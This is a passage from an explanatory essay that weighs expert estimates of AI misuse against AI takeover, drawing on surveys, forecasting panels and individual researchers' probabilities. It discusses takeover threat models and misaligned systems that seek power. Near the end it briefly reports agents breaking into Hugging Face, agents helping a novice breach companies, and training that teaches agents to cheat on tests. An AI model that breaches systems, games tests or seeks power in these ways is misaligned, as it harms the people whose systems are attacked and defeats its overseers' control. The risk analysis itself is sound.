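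The last row assumes that every takeover kills more than 800 million people, but AI systems could take control without killing that many. If half of takeovers stayed below that threshold, takeover's figure would be about 7%, still far above 0.1%. Counting only deaths is also an odd way to measure takeover, because the loss of control would matter even if nobody died.

### Where constant rates mislead

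Real rates would change from year to year. If better defences cut the misuse rate in the first example by a fifth each year, the chance of a misuse catastrophe at some point in ten years would fall from 9.5% to a little over 4%. If more capable agents raised the rate by a fifth each year, the chance would rise to about 23%. Both effects are happening at once, and it isn't clear which is faster.

The two rates also affect each other. A terrible attack might lead governments to restrict AI, which would lower the risk of takeover, or it might leave them too weak to supervise AI companies, which would raise that risk. Both effects change which catastrophe is likelier over the whole period, but not which comes first. Rapid progress in AI would probably also raise m and t together, while success in making AI obedient would lower t and could raise m.

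Attacks aren't independent either. Imitators could quickly follow the first success, even if the average over many decades were low.

A deeper objection is that a catastrophe may build up gradually rather than happen as a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of a decisive AI takeover with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken economies and political systems until they can't recover. Misuse, accidents and misaligned systems could all contribute. On this view, it may be impossible to say which danger came first, because the damage would have many causes and no clear date.

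### What recent panels expect

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

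On average, the experts estimated a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause harm at that level if governments and companies took no new precautions, and about a 17% chance that misalignment would. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figures were 12% and 9%. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, they also chose weapons and cyberattacks most often.

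That puts misuse slightly ahead, but the lead is too small to rely on. The 95% confidence interval for the 21% runs from 15% to 28%, which easily includes the figure for misalignment. The experts rated only risks they knew about, and the number rating each one ranged from 34 to 163, so the two figures come from partly different people. Specialists may also worry more than others about the danger they study, and a few very high answers can raise an average.

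The study's categories don't quite match misuse by private individuals and AI takeover. Its website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the definitions the experts used. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes national armies' autonomous weapons. The misalignment category covers any AI that acts against human goals or ethical standards, so it could include an agent accident that cost $100 billion as well as a takeover. A further category, "dangerous capabilities", got 21.5% and covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems. Both dangers compared here must therefore be less likely than the headline figures suggest, but nobody can tell by how much.

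The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how the threshold affects forecasts. It reports answers that a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public submitted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question asked for the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

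Another question asked about a catastrophe that would kill over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

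For 2050, raising the threshold from 50 deaths to roughly 800 million reduces the probability from 62% to between 1% and 5%. Part of the drop occurs because an event could meet the lower threshold through damage alone, whatever its death toll. Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything so deadly could happen. Estimates that assume constant rates leave out links like this one.

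The panel didn't give separate probabilities for misuse and takeover, but it discussed what might cause the smaller event. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer named transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon, and the institute doesn't list takeover among the leading causes. This supports the idea that the first disaster to pass a low threshold could be an accident. It gives less support to the fear that an AI-assisted massacre will come first, unless the massacre is a cyberattack.

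The experts thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives about a 16% chance by 2031. Saeri's experts gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a higher chance, 21%, even though their deadline was earlier and their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher.

The difference may come from the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event, while Saeri and colleagues asked about harm over five years, so some experts in the second survey may have added up many smaller crimes. Cybercrime losses can reach $100 billion when added up over five years. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 even if AI improved slowly. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are specialists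 in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

### A single figure for extinction

An estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, got far more attention than either panel. In September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

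Hubinger's figure doesn't separate misuse from takeover, so it can't show which worries him more. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting, adds that he called the risk from existing models low and was worried that AI might soon start to improve itself. That sounds more like a fear of losing control of AI than of criminals using it.

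Hubinger's estimate is also much higher than the panel's forecasts. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's figure is at least twice as high, for a far worse outcome in less than half the time. He may know things about unreleased models that the panel didn't, but people who already thought the danger was large are also more likely to choose to work on alignment.

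Other well-known estimates have the same defect. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk at 10 to 20%, and Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go very badly. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who give such numbers mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

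### Older estimates

A few older estimates, made before agents were in wide use, did separate the dangers. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 of the 135 they contacted replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the one that had happened.

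Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, many systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence eventually fail catastrophically. In the third, which is slower, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. The other two were a war that AI made worse and intentional misuse outside such a war.

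The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total, at least four times the median for misuse. But people tend to give a category more probability when a questionnaire divides it into more parts, and this one divided misalignment into three scenarios while keeping misuse as one. Respondents rated misuse about as likely as any single misalignment scenario, which is surprisingly high given that the survey asked only about existential catastrophes.

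The respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (complete certainty). For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more.

The definition of a catastrophe was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI could have prevented, if people had built one in time. Clarke and colleagues confirmed that they meant to include such cases, and advised readers to treat the results only as signposts.

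In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He attributed 11 percentage points of that to takeover and nearly as much, 9 points, to other causes such as more destructive war or terrorism.

Christiano put the chance of AI takeover itself higher, at 22%, because he thought people might well survive one. Takeover therefore looks only slightly likelier than the alternatives if catastrophe means the death of most humans, but clearly likelier if it also includes lasting loss of control. His 9% includes wars between states, so it isn't an estimate of misuse by private individuals alone. His ten-year period begins when powerful AI arrives, so his figures don't cover attacks before then.

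He warned that his answers changed from day to day and were precise to only about half a significant figure. According to Axios, when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that building superintelligence without better alignment would probably mean permanently losing control of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the largest forecasting exercise of that period, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who went through four stages of forecasting and debate. Saeri and colleagues report that participants estimated a roughly 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. Forecasts from the tournament and a later study put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least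 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. That is far below the 17% and 21% from Saeri's panel, as one would expect when the threshold is 800 times as many deaths and financial losses don't count.

Surveys of AI researchers are larger but less useful for ranking the two routes. In an early 2020s survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 to 10% chance of extinction from human-level AI. That figure again combines all the ways extinction could happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an earlier survey, from 2012 to 2014, in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. People who thought the subject was silly may not have replied.

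None of these studies asked the same people to estimate both misuse by private individuals and AI takeover at the same threshold and over the same years. The 2025 and 2026 panels are no more precise on this point than the 2020 survey.

### Where the disagreement lies

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that months of structured discussion hardly narrowed the disagreement among 22 experts and forecasters. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

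In *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find out where such arguments diverge. They collected what guests said about AI risk in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They then used several language models to break each argument into its premises and sort these into present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values.

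The researchers compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk. Each pair had one optimistic and one pessimistic argument, usually from guests who had never debated each other. The researchers judged that 82% of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions. In those pairs they looked for root disagreements, meaning ones that don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

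| What the speakers disagreed about | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 40.1% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |

Present facts made up nearly 39% of the premises but caused only about half as many root disagreements as that share would suggest. Forecasts caused more than twice as many.

As an example, the study compares Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated, with Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who thinks nobody can control superintelligence forever. They agree on what AI can do now, and both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with each person's AI assistant blocking hostile AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and he thinks a single failure could be final. LeCun applies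 his argument to AI-assisted biological weapons as well as rogue superintelligence, so his belief in AI defences makes him less worried about both misuse and takeover.

The guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts, and language models may misread what a speaker meant. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check didn't cover the later comparison of opposing arguments. Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists, not people who fear misuse with people who fear takeover.

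Still, the pattern fits the dispute over which danger is greater. Both sides accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and that a novice used agents to breach 14 companies. They disagree about whether training that teaches an agent to cheat on a test would also lead a more capable agent to seek lasting power, and about whether an agent that can guide a novice through a break-in could also guide a novice through making a weapon.
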